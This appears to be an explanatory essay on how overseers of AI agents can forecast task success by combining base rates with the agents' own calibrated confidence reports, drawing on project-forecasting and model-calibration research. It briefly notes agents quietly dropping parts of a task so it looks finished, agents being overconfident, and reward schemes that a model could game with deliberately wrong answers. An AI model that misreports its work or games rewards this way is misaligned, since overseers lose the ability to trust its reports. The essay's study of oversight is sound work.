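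One failure is weak evidence against the forecasts, since about one project in five would exceed its budget even if every budget had an 80% chance of being enough. Themsen's case does show a weakness in judging the method by cost alone, because a project can stay close to its budget by delivering less. The Edinburgh planners also cut back their route. An overseer of an AI agent could make a similar mistake by counting a task as complete when the agent has quietly dropped part of it.

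Cantarelli and colleagues find that research generally favours reference-class forecasting, with important exceptions. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, reference-class forecasts were the most accurate before the design stage, but regression models did better once detailed estimates were available. Researchers who examined 110 Icelandic transport projects saw no urgent need for the method, because the road authority's existing forecasts were good enough.

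The least favorable result for the method comes from a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, which found that reference-class forecasts would not have improved the projects' overall economic performance. The forecasts would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building. A planner who adds the same percentage to every dam's cost will reject the ones with the smallest expected benefits, whether or not their original estimates were sound. An overseer who relies on a single base rate would similarly turn down tasks the agent could have done along with those it couldn't.

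### The dispute over data and causes

In 2018 the researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui published an attack on Flyvbjerg's work, calling its findings "fake news" and "myths". Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018), accusing the critics of basic statistical errors. The two sides disagreed about where to start measuring an overrun, whether the sample was good enough, and why costs rise.

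Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected to measuring overruns from the decision to build. They preferred the budget at contract signing, which comes later and usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the contract budget is the right starting point for judging a contractor. They wanted to know whether politicians had accurate figures when they approved a project, and a later budget cannot show that. This is a good answer, but it means that an uplift applies only to estimates made at the same stage as the ones it was calculated from.

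The critics also said that the original sample of 258 projects was unrepresentative and should have contained 383. Flyvbjerg and colleagues correctly replied that the required sample size hardly depends on population size when the population is large. They agreed that the sample was unrepresentative and said they had pointed this out in 2002. They think the true overruns are probably larger, partly because managers of badly run projects have reasons to withhold their data. If so, the uplifts are too small, and a larger sample would not fix this if the same managers still withheld their data.

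The deepest disagreement is about what causes cost overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues blame bias, including the deliberate understatement of costs to win approval. Love and his co-authors give more weight to changes in scope, complexity and the limits of foresight. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019), Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy in transport rested on "methodological artifacts".

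In their review, Cantarelli and colleagues consider the question far from settled. They have ties to both camps, since Cantarelli signed the 2018 reply and her co-author Jeffrey Pinto has written with Love. They note that some studies found no optimism among estimators and others found pessimism. They also point out that the original experiments on optimism tested individuals, whereas teams usually estimate the cost of large projects.

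A forecaster can use an uplift without knowing why projects overrun. If rail projects overrun by 40%, a 40% uplift works equally well whether the cause is optimistic planners or clients who keep changing the plans, as long as the cause affects future projects just as much. The cause matters when conditions change. Better training might make planners less optimistic, which would make the old uplift too large, but it would not reduce overruns caused by poor ground.

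Critics also argue that past data cannot account for problems nobody has thought of, which is only partly right because the data reflect many surprises that planners had not foreseen. But the data cannot include events without precedent, and Flyvbjerg accepts that the method may fail to predict them.

### How agent tasks differ

Infrastructure planners forecast a quantity that can take many values. A railway can go 5% or 150% over budget, and the funder needs the whole distribution to decide how much money to reserve. An agent's task often has only two outcomes, success or failure, so the distribution reduces to a single number, the base rate, and there is no uplift to read off. The overseer instead applies her tolerance for risk when she decides how high the chance of success must be before she delegates the task.

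A forecaster can use Flyvbjerg's procedure for an agent's running time or cost. Suppose an agent estimates that a job will take an hour, and 80% of similar past jobs took no more than 1.6 times the agent's estimate. Allowing 96 minutes would give it about an 80% chance of finishing in time.

The other large difference is in how quickly evidence accumulates. Rail projects take years, and the Department had only 46 of them in 2004. An overseer may be able to run an agent on hundreds of tasks at little cost, especially if a computer can check the results. For n independent tasks with a success rate of p, the standard error of the measured rate is

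√(p(1 − p)/n)

At a success rate of 50%, this is about 7 percentage points for 46 tasks and 2.5 points for 400.

She can also have an agent attempt the same task 20 times from the same starting point, whereas a transport ministry cannot repeat a railway project. The repeated attempts give her a success rate for that exact task, so she doesn't need to decide which other tasks resemble it. But they are less useful for predicting the result of a new task than attempts at 20 different tasks, because the 20 attempts all share whatever makes that one task easy or hard.

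An overseer with a long record of varied tasks can recalibrate the agent's estimates and measure how well they distinguish successes from failures, as well as calculate one correction for a whole class.

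## The case for relying on the agent's own estimate

An agent can inspect a task before estimating its chances of success, while an overseer's record of past tasks, however long, contains nothing about the next one. The agent can read the repository, which holds the project's code and history, and notice that the tests need a password nobody has supplied. Or it may recognise a bug that is common in other software. The average success rate for similar tasks gives the same forecast in both cases.

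### What more information is worth

In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to statistical prediction on similar grounds, in a passage that Meehl later quoted. Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because the outcome depends on the causes in that person's life. A defender of base rates can reply that 80% is the right forecast for anybody who knows only the delinquent's background. But somebody who knows more should forecast differently, and an agent that has read the code knows more about its task than how often similar tasks get completed.

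For a calibrated forecaster, the gain from extra information has a simple form. If p is the overall success rate and I is what the forecaster knows about each task, then

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) − Var(P(success | I))

The first term is the score of an accurate base rate, and the variance is the forecaster's resolution. Since a variance cannot be negative, extra information never worsens a calibrated forecaster's expected score.

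Suppose an agent completes 30% of its tasks, and one task in five is impossible because a password is missing. It therefore completes 37.5% of the rest. If the agent checks for the password and forecasts 0% or 37.5% accordingly, its Brier score is 0.1875, compared with 0.21 for the base rate (lower is better). But if it added 15 percentage points to every estimate, its score would rise to 0.21, the same as the base rate's.

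### Broken legs

Meehl used a broken leg as an example of a fact that should override the statistics. Suppose a sociologist has an equation that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. The sociologist should abandon the equation if he learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the equation to include, but anyone can verify this one, and it has an obvious effect on whether the professor will go.

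If a coding agent lacks a password it needs, it can say so, and the overseer can check this in a minute. The agent's sense that a bug looks familiar is harder to check. It is also weaker evidence about the outcome, because recognising the bug removes only one of many ways to fail, while a single missing requirement can make the task impossible.

An exception to the base rate can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose an overseer normally forecasts the base rate p, but forecasts zero whenever the agent reports a fatal obstacle. Her Brier score improves if the agent would succeed on fewer than p/2 of those tasks. If she instead forecasts certain success whenever the agent recognises the bug, her score improves only if it succeeds on more than (1 + p)/2 of those tasks. At a base rate of 30%, the thresholds are 15% and 65%.

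The usual objection is that people treat too many cases as exceptions to the statistical prediction. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The paper reports suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and were less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

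The judges' record is a strong argument against letting every forecaster override the statistics, but it also shows that some judges can make good use of private information. An overseer could learn which group of judges her agent resembles by logging each exception it raises, letting it attempt some of those tasks anyway, and recording the results.

### Teaching models what they know

Developers can also train an agent's judgment far more directly than anyone can train a judge's. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were overconfident, but their developers may not have rewarded them for accurately forecasting their own success.

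In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic gave an early demonstration that a model can learn to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. They collected 30 answers from a model to each of a large set of trivia questions, then trained it to predict how often it would answer each one correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". On new trivia questions, their largest model's predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86.

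The model's predictions also responded to material it had not seen in training. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model put its chance of knowing at 18%. When Kadavath and colleagues placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the figure rose to 78%. This is similar to an agent becoming more confident after finding the right file. But incorrect hints partly fooled the model on maths problems, so a misleading comment in the code might raise an agent's confidence too.

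The skill transferred unevenly to other tasks. After training only on trivia, the largest model gave uniformly low predictions when asked to supply the last word of a passage. Its AUROC on that task was 0.61, and its Brier score was 0.43, which is worse than always predicting 50%. When Kadavath and colleagues added this and two other kinds of task to the training, the figures improved to 0.85 and 0.11. The broader training also raised the AUROC on school maths problems, which the model had not trained on, from 0.62 to 0.75.

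### Training with proper scoring rules

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, adjusting a model so that its answers get more reward. A common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and sounding certain about a wrong answer doesn't lower the reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

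reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the answer has a true chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)²

The model earns most by choosing the answer with the highest probability p of being correct and stating a confidence q equal to p. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related method, used to train a clinical agent, as a betting game in which confident answers bring the largest wins when right and the largest losses when wrong.

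The correctness term removes an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. With a Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that strategy earns 0, while an answer with a 40% chance of being right, given with 40% confidence, earns 0.16 on average. Damani and colleagues show that not every proper score works here. With a logarithmic penalty instead, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

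They tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters. Each question required facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers had removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The model had to detect when it lacked needed information, much as an agent might have to detect that it lacks a password. Compared with ordinary training, the new reward cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 63% to 62%.

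The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21. Always forecasting the base rate of 62% would have scored about 0.235 and so achieved most of that improvement, but the trained model still did slightly better.

Its results on unfamiliar questions support self-reports more strongly. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict from past results whether each answer was right. On the original kind of question, this model did nearly as well as the self-reports, with an AUROC of 0.66. Across six other sets of questions, its AUROC fell to 0.58, while the self-reports stayed at 0.68. An agent's trained judgment may therefore be most useful where the overseer has no relevant record. However, the self-reports were still poorly calibrated on those questions, with an ECE of 0.21.

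### Predicting the outcome of a whole task

A model's answer to a question is right or wrong as soon as the model gives it, but an agent may take dozens of actions before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. In October 2026, Ashutosh Hathidara of the software company SAP adapted the training to this problem in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*. At each step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole episode would succeed. After the episode, Hathidara scored each of these estimates against the final result and gave a higher reward for a lower Brier score. The agent attempted each training task six times and was trained on how each attempt's result and confidence reward compared with the average for that task. Smaller terms rewarded the agent for stating its confidence in the right format and for spreading out its estimates or keeping them away from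 0% and 100%.

The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Hathidara trained four versions with slightly different calibration rewards, plus a control rewarded for completing tasks and using the right format but not for accurate confidence.

| Result on ALFWorld | Untrained | Control | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that succeeded | 20% | 19% | 19–20% |
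| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| Brier score, first three steps | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.137–0.157 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC, first step only | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Success among the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |

Training improved the agents' forecasts without making them worse at the chores. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest stated confidence, 56–66% belonged to successful episodes, about three times the base rate of 20%. But the figure for the untrained agent was already 49%, and the improvement for one of the four versions could have been due to chance.

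Hathidara remarks that much of the drop in ECE came from the agent learning the base rate. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful episodes. This share is lower than the 20% success rate because failed episodes have more steps. A constant forecast equal to the share of steps in successful episodes would have scored between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the trained agents. Over the first three steps, the trained agents did slightly better than a constant forecast, which would have scored about 0.15 to 0.16.

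### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent's confidence can be higher in successful episodes for three reasons: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the agent has reached a particular point in the episode. An overseer choosing which tasks to delegate wants to know how hard each task is. When deciding whether to stop a run, she needs to know whether this attempt is going worse than another attempt at the same task would. She doesn't need the agent's estimate to know how far the run has gone, because she can count the steps.

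Hathidara separated these influences by changing which steps the AUROC compared. He isolated difficulty by replacing each confidence estimate with the average for its task, so that only differences between tasks could affect the result. He isolated foresight about an attempt by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. In a stricter version, he compared them only at the same step number.

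A forecast based only on the step number, falling with each step, reached an AUROC of at least 0.82 over whole episodes, higher than any of the agents' own estimates. It did well because successful episodes ended sooner, so late steps came mostly from failures. Over the first three steps it was no better than guessing, so the early results are more informative.

Most of the agent's gain came from better ranking of tasks by how likely it was to complete them. In a separate check, the untrained agent's most likely response at the first step was an estimate of exactly 50% on all 64 tasks. After training, its first estimate contained some information about which tasks it would complete, before it had seen the result of any action. Over the first three steps, the AUROC between tasks rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90. Only one version's rise was statistically significant, and the control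 reached 0.86 without any reward for accurate confidence.

The agent did not clearly improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one. Within the same task, its early AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. Hathidara chose this measure in advance as the main test, and none of the versions passed it. Only 15 to 20 tasks had both successes and failures, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected. The training method may also explain the result. When all six attempts at a task ended the same way, the agent had no contrast to learn from, so training pushed its confidence towards that result from the first step onwards.

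Even the better ranking would not have helped an overseer much in choosing which tasks to delegate. If the overseer had assigned only the half of the tasks with the highest average early confidence, 36% of attempts would have succeeded when the tasks were chosen by the untrained agent's estimates, and 35–36% when they were chosen by the trained agents'.

In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the trained agent did get better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts early on, but Hathidara could not tell whether the calibration reward was responsible. The agent's AUROC within tasks was still only 0.51 over the first three steps, where 0.5 is chance. On ALFWorld, a 14-billion-parameter model's overall AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, a difference that could be due to chance. Both models belong to the Qwen2.5 family from 2024 and are far weaker than current frontier agents. The experiments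 show that this kind of training can work, but not how much a stronger agent would learn from it.

### Knowledge that an outsider lacks

An agent may rank tasks well only because it recognises which ones are hard for everyone, in which case another model or an experienced engineer could make the same forecast. Kadavath and colleagues checked for this by comparing two models trained on different data, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was 46% on questions that only it got right and 41% on questions that only the second model got right. The corresponding figures for the second model were 48% and 41%. Each model's estimates therefore reflected what it in particular could answer, but only slightly.

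Later researchers found that models had little or no advantage in predicting their own answers on ordinary sets of questions. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict which exam questions Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's were right 78.2% of the time. Records of past answers were more useful. A much smaller model trained on the records of eight models distinguished Llama's correct answers from its incorrect ones far better than Llama's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.265 higher. Its input included both the question and the answer, so, like the formulas Meehl favoured, it had more information than a base rate provides.

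Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Masked by Consensus* that such tests hide self-knowledge because models usually get the same questions right and wrong. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity while it read the question or another model's. On questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own activity predicted its correctness about 5% better for factual questions, but no better for maths. The researchers think this is because each model remembers different facts. A coding agent might likewise know better than an outsider whether it remembers an obscure library, but be no better at judging whether its reasoning about a bug is sound.

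These experiments used questions that a model answers in one go. During a long task, an agent also learns from the files it opens and the errors it encounters. An overseer or a second model could usually read the same information in the agent's log, but that takes longer than asking the agent for an estimate. Much of the practical case for self-reports therefore rests on saving time rather than on knowledge that only the agent could have.

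An overseer should rely on the agent's own estimates only if they distinguish successes from failures among tasks that otherwise look alike to her. If she has a statistical predictor based on features such as task length, she can test this by grouping tasks to which it gives similar chances of success and measuring the AUROC of the agent's estimates within each group. An AUROC of 0.5 means the estimates add nothing to the predictor, and a reliably higher one means they are useful. To rely on them alone, she also needs them to have a better Brier score than the predictor. The agent would then have to account for most of what the features reveal, as well as something they miss.

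Hathidara compared the agent's confidence with its step count, its output length and the probabilities it gave to its own words, but not with the type of task. ALFWorld's tasks fall into a few types, such as heating or cleaning an object. An overseer who knew the success rate for each type might have ranked the tasks as well as the agent did.

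## The case for adjusting: start from the base rate and revise it

An agent's estimate can contain knowledge about a task and still be much too high. Kahneman and Tversky saw the same problem in human experts, and in a 1977 report they proposed a way to use both the expert's estimate and the base rate.

### Kahneman and Tversky's correction

Suppose an editor reads a manuscript and thinks that only one recent novel in twenty has impressed him more. He will probably predict sales in the top 5%. Kahneman and Tversky point out that this would be sound only if his impressions predicted sales perfectly. If his impressions had no relation to sales, his best forecast for every manuscript would be the average. Most forecasters' impressions are partly predictive, so their forecasts should fall between the average and what their impressions suggest.

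The procedure has five steps. The forecaster picks a reference class, finds the average and spread of its outcomes, asks the expert for an intuitive estimate, works out how well such estimates predict outcomes, and then calculates

estimate = mean + r(intuition − mean)

Here r is the correlation between the expert's past predictions and what happened. If there are no records, the forecaster can ask how often the expert would correctly pick the better-selling of two books. For an expert who would be right 80% of the time, r is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. If books of this type sell 4,000 copies on average and the expert predicts 12,000, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. Kahneman and Tversky warned that experts may overrate their own predictive ability, because hindsight makes past outcomes look more predictable than they were. They suggested the procedure but had not evaluated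 it systematically.

A moderate correlation improves forecasts less than most people expect. For a task that either succeeds or fails, the best straight-line correction of an estimate has a Brier score of

p(1 − p)(1 − r²)

where p is the base rate. For the academic work in Buehler and colleagues' second study, where r was 0.29, this comes to about 0.213, compared with 0.233 for the base rate and 0.35 at best for the students' own ratings. That beats both alternatives, but nearly all the improvement over the students' ratings comes from the base rate.

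The 1977 formula corrects estimates that are too extreme, but it assumes that the estimates are about right on average, which is often false for AI agents. The earlier agent gave five tasks a 90% chance and completed three, then gave five others a 60% chance and completed none. Its estimates correlate with the outcomes at 0.65, but they average 75%, while the base rate is 30%.

| Forecasting rule | Forecast where the agent gave 90% | Forecast where it gave 60% | Brier score |
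|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own estimate | 90% | 60% | 0.345 |
| Base rate | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Kahneman and Tversky's formula, r = 0.65 | 69% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Same formula with the best possible weight, 0.2 | 42% | 36% | 0.20 |
| Agent's average subtracted first, then rescaled | 60% | 0% | 0.12 |

Moving 65% of the way from the base rate towards the agent's estimates brings back so much of the inflation that the result is worse than the base rate alone. Even the best possible weight improves on the base rate very little. The method in the last row does much better because it compares each estimate with the agent's average of 75%, so an estimate of 90% raises the forecast above the base rate and an estimate of 60% lowers it. An overseer therefore has to learn from past tasks how high the agent's estimates usually are and how much the chance of success differs when two estimates differ.

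### The version for probabilities

A straight-line correction can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. Statisticians avoid this by working with the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The correction then becomes

logit(corrected) = a + b · logit(self-report)

The three positions in the dispute correspond to different values of a and b in this formula. If b = 0, the agent's estimate has no effect and the best value of a is the logit of the base rate, so the overseer has replaced the estimate with the base rate. If a = 0 and b = 1, she uses the estimate unchanged. Other values adjust the estimate. In that case, a corrects for general optimism or pessimism, and b controls how much the corrected forecast changes when the agent's estimate does.

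Suppose b is 0.5 and an agent typically reports 80% on tasks that it completes 30% of the time. Setting a to −1.54 turns a report of 80% into 30%, a report of 95% into 48%, and a report of 50% into 18%.

The overseer can estimate a and b from data instead of choosing them by judgment. She logs each self-report with its outcome and fits a logistic regression, which finds the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Reports of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite logits, so she has to cap them first, say at 1% and 99%. If the agent's reports contain no information, b will be near zero. It can exceed 1 when the reports vary too little, and it will be negative if the agent tends to be more confident on the tasks it fails. The overseer can therefore use the fitted values to decide between replacing, relying and adjusting, though the values will be rough if the log is short.

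With one a and a positive b, this correction leaves the AUROC unchanged. The overseer can also improve the ranking of tasks if she knows the base rates of different types:

logit(corrected) = logit(base rate for this type) + b · (logit(self-report) − c)

where c is the logit of the agent's typical report. If the agent reports 80% for both a routine bug fix and a large redesign, this formula can still rank the bug fix higher. Types with few past tasks will need to borrow strength from the others.

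### Treating the report as evidence

Bayes' rule gives another way to make the same adjustment. The overseer treats the agent's report as a piece of evidence and asks how much more often she sees it before successes than before failures. This ratio is the likelihood ratio, and

odds after the report = odds from the base rate × likelihood ratio

Suppose an agent puts its chance of success at 90% or more on 80% of the tasks it completes and on 60% of those it fails. Out of 1,000 tasks with a base rate of 30%, it will give an estimate this high on 240 of the 300 successes and 420 of the 700 failures. The chance of success after such an estimate is 240/660, or 36%. If the base rate were 80%, the chance after the same estimate would be 84%.

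| Agent's report | Share of successes | Share of failures | Likelihood ratio | Corrected, base rate 30% | Corrected, base rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 36% | 84% |
| From 50% up to 90% | 15% | 20% | 0.75 | 24% | 75% |
| Below 50% | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 10% | 50% |

This agent's doubts are much more informative than its confidence. At a base rate of 30%, adjusting for all three kinds of report improves the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20. About two-thirds of that gain comes from the reports below 50%, although the agent gives them on fewer than one task in six.

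When the base rate is 30%, no report from this agent can raise the forecast above 36%, so an overseer who needs a 50% chance before she delegates will never delegate such a task on the agent's word. Kahneman and Tversky expected experts to object, similarly, that corrected forecasts hardly ever predict an exceptional outcome. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others exceptional. To justify a higher forecast, the overseer needs evidence that separates successes from failures better than the agent's report does, such as results from a test suite.

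The 84% figure also depends on the likelihood ratio being the same for both sets of tasks. If the agent is better at predicting failure on easy tasks than on hard ones, the overseer needs a separate ratio for each.

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) applies Bayes' rule in an AI forecasting system. The system takes its starting probability from a quantitative model and multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. This is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another once the outcome is known, and reports from two copies of one agent rarely are. If both copies say "90% or more", multiplying the odds by 1.33 twice gives a probability of 43%. But if the second copy always repeats the first, its report adds no information, and the probability should stay at the 36% reached after the first report.

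Agreement between copies can also mislead when it determines how far a forecast is adjusted. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) runs a model several times on the same question, averages the forecasts in logits, and pulls the average towards a crowd estimate or base rate, more strongly when the runs disagree. This needs no log of past outcomes, but it leaves the estimate almost unchanged if the model is wrong in the same way every time. People make a similar mistake when they trust a little consistent evidence more than a lot of mixed evidence, which Kahneman and Tversky listed among the causes of overconfidence. Recorded outcomes are needed to estimate how much to correct an agent with a steady bias.

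### When a worse forecaster still helps

An overseer might think that she should ignore an agent whose estimates score worse than the base rate. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, show why this doesn't follow. They start with an existing forecast g and move it towards a model's forecast f:

combined forecast = g + λ(f − g)

This is Kahneman and Tversky's formula with g in place of the class average and λ in place of r. If y is the outcome, the weight that gives the best Brier score is

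λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

where E means the average over tasks. The numerator measures whether the model tends to disagree with g in the direction of the truth. If it does, its forecast is useful even when it is less accurate than g. For the ten tasks above, with the base rate as g, this formula gives the weight of 0.2 in the table.

Tiwari and her co-authors tested the idea on 4,974 questions about world events, such as interest-rate decisions. The existing forecasts came from prediction markets, crowds of forecasters and statistical models. After calibration, the best of four language models had a Brier score 25% worse than these forecasts. But combining all four models with the existing forecasts, using weights learned only from questions already resolved, improved the score by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). More complicated ways of combining them were not detectably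 better.

The gain is real but small, and the models were forecasting world events rather than their own success. They had no access to search and came from the older gpt-oss and Llama families. The models contributed larger corrections in markets with little trading and in small crowds, possibly because those forecasts left out more of the information the models had. This is encouraging for an overseer, because a base rate leaves out everything about the particular task, so an agent that has read the code may have more to add.

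### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran tournaments in which teams forecast political and economic events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a training course of an hour or less. The course taught them to look for comparison classes (the project's term for reference classes), update on new evidence, average several estimates and watch for common biases. In each of the four years, the trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than those of untrained volunteers.

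This is good evidence that the course helped, but it cannot show how much of the benefit came from comparison classes. In the first year, the project gave another group a different course, on considering best and worst cases and questioning one's assumptions. That group improved by 11%, compared with 10% for the group that learned about comparison classes.

In the fourth year, the project asked trained forecasters to tick boxes for the principles they had used. Forecasts with the comparison-class box ticked were the most accurate. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, consider this far from decisive because people are poor at reporting how they reached a judgment, so they trained a text classifier to detect comparison classes in forecasters' written reasons. When asked whether North Korea would launch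 a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017, which is the sort of reasoning the classifier was trained to detect.

Among 485 forecasters in a 2019 tournament, use of comparison classes correlated with accuracy at 0.18. In the Good Judgment Project's data on 69,263 forecasts, the correlation was 0.32. In the fourth year alone it was 0.33, compared with 0.15 for the ticked boxes. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters, and 0.32 accounts for about 10%.

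These correlations may overstate the benefit of comparison classes, since skilled forecasters also do other things well. They write more, and longer explanations are more likely to mention a comparison class. However, Karvetski and colleagues found that comparison classes predicted accuracy better than length did. The classifier's ratings also had a correlation of only 0.52 with human ratings of the same texts.

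Weighing opposing considerations predicted accuracy about as well, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 in the two datasets. More accurate forecasters tended both to mention past cases and to weigh arguments about the present one. This fits the case for adjusting better than the case for using a base rate alone, though neither analysis measured how far forecasters moved from their base rates.

### Asking a model to make the adjustment itself

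An overseer could try to get the same benefit by telling the agent to start from a base rate. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tested this in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), using 100 questions about events in late 2024. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a plain request for a probability and 37 variations on it. In one variation, "Base Rate First", they told the model to consider how often similar events had happened, start from that frequency and adjust for the details of the case.

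| Added instruction | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change, simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would turn out this way | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Base Rate First | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 |

Negative numbers are improvements. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so Base Rate First improved them by roughly 5–7%. After correcting for the number of prompts tested, this gain was statistically significant only in the simpler analysis, which ignored differences in question difficulty and model ability. The harm from the Bayesian prompt, which told models to start with a prior and update it, was significant in both analyses.

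In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No prompt reliably helped. Combining Base Rate First with an instruction to reason step by step made no difference in the main analysis, and a prompt that had the model work through a series of odds made forecasts worse by 0.023.

All these models are now old, and newer ones may handle the arithmetic better. But giving a model more information seems to help more than telling it how to think. In *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), access to a news archive and a tool for running code improved the Brier scores of all 12 models tested. GPT-5.5 went from 0.698 to 0.564, an improvement of 19%. (These scores are higher because many questions had several possible answers, and the score adds up the errors on all of them.)

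The prompts also tested a weaker method than an overseer can use. The models had to recall or guess a base rate and then decide how far to move from it, whereas an overseer with a log can measure the base rate and calculate the adjustment. The failure of the Bayesian prompt is a reason to do that calculation outside the model, much as Meehl's followers would let an expert collect the facts and a formula combine them.

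### Counting the base rate twice

Adjusting goes wrong if the agent's estimate already accounts for its record. Suppose the agent completes 30% of such tasks and reports an estimate of 36% that correctly reflects this. The overseer should use that estimate unchanged. If she treats it as fresh evidence and multiplies its odds by the odds of the base rate, she gets 19%.

Fitting a and b guards against this as long as the logged reports came from an agent with the same knowledge. For an agent that already uses its record well, the fitted values will be close to a = 0 and b = 1, and the formula will barely change its estimates. The problem arises if somebody gives the agent a memory of its past results but the overseer keeps the old values of a and b.

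Telling the agent the base rate can also make its estimate less useful to combine with that base rate. When Tiwari and colleagues showed a model the existing forecast before asking for its own, the largest possible improvement in Brier score from combining the two fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072. Presumably the model moved towards the number it had seen, so its answer added less new information. An overseer who plans to combine the two numbers herself should therefore ask for the agent's estimate before telling it the base rate. If she plans to use only the agent's final estimate, she has more reason to tell it the base rate first.

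### Adjustments that undo the correction

At the end of Kahneman and Tversky's procedure, the expert hears an explanation of the corrected figure and may accept it, keep the original or choose a figure in between. This respects the expert's knowledge, but it can also bring back the original bias. The Edinburgh tram planners brought back optimism this way when they reduced their uplift and then dropped it.

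An overseer could do the same with an agent. Suppose the agent reports 90%, the formula gives 36%, and the agent then argues that this task is unusually well specified. If she moves halfway from 36% to 90%, she will forecast 63%. When the true chance for such tasks is 36%, this adds about 0.07 to her expected Brier score on them. Moving from the base rate of 30% to 36% had improved the score by only 0.004, so she would have done far better to ignore the agent and forecast 30%.

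Her mistake is a second form of double counting. The clear specification is probably one of the reasons the agent said 90%, and the formula already weights that estimate by the agent's track record. She should adjust her forecast further only for a fact that the agent's estimate did not reflect, or for a fact she can check that nearly settles the outcome, such as a missing password.

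## How much agents' self-reports reveal about success

To correct an agent's estimates, an overseer needs to know how inflated they usually are and whether the agent is more confident about the tasks it goes on to complete. Barkan and colleagues (December 2025) and Kaddour and colleagues (February 2026) measured both. Both groups found that agents were very overconfident and had, at best, a modest ability to tell successes from failures.

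### How inflated the estimates are

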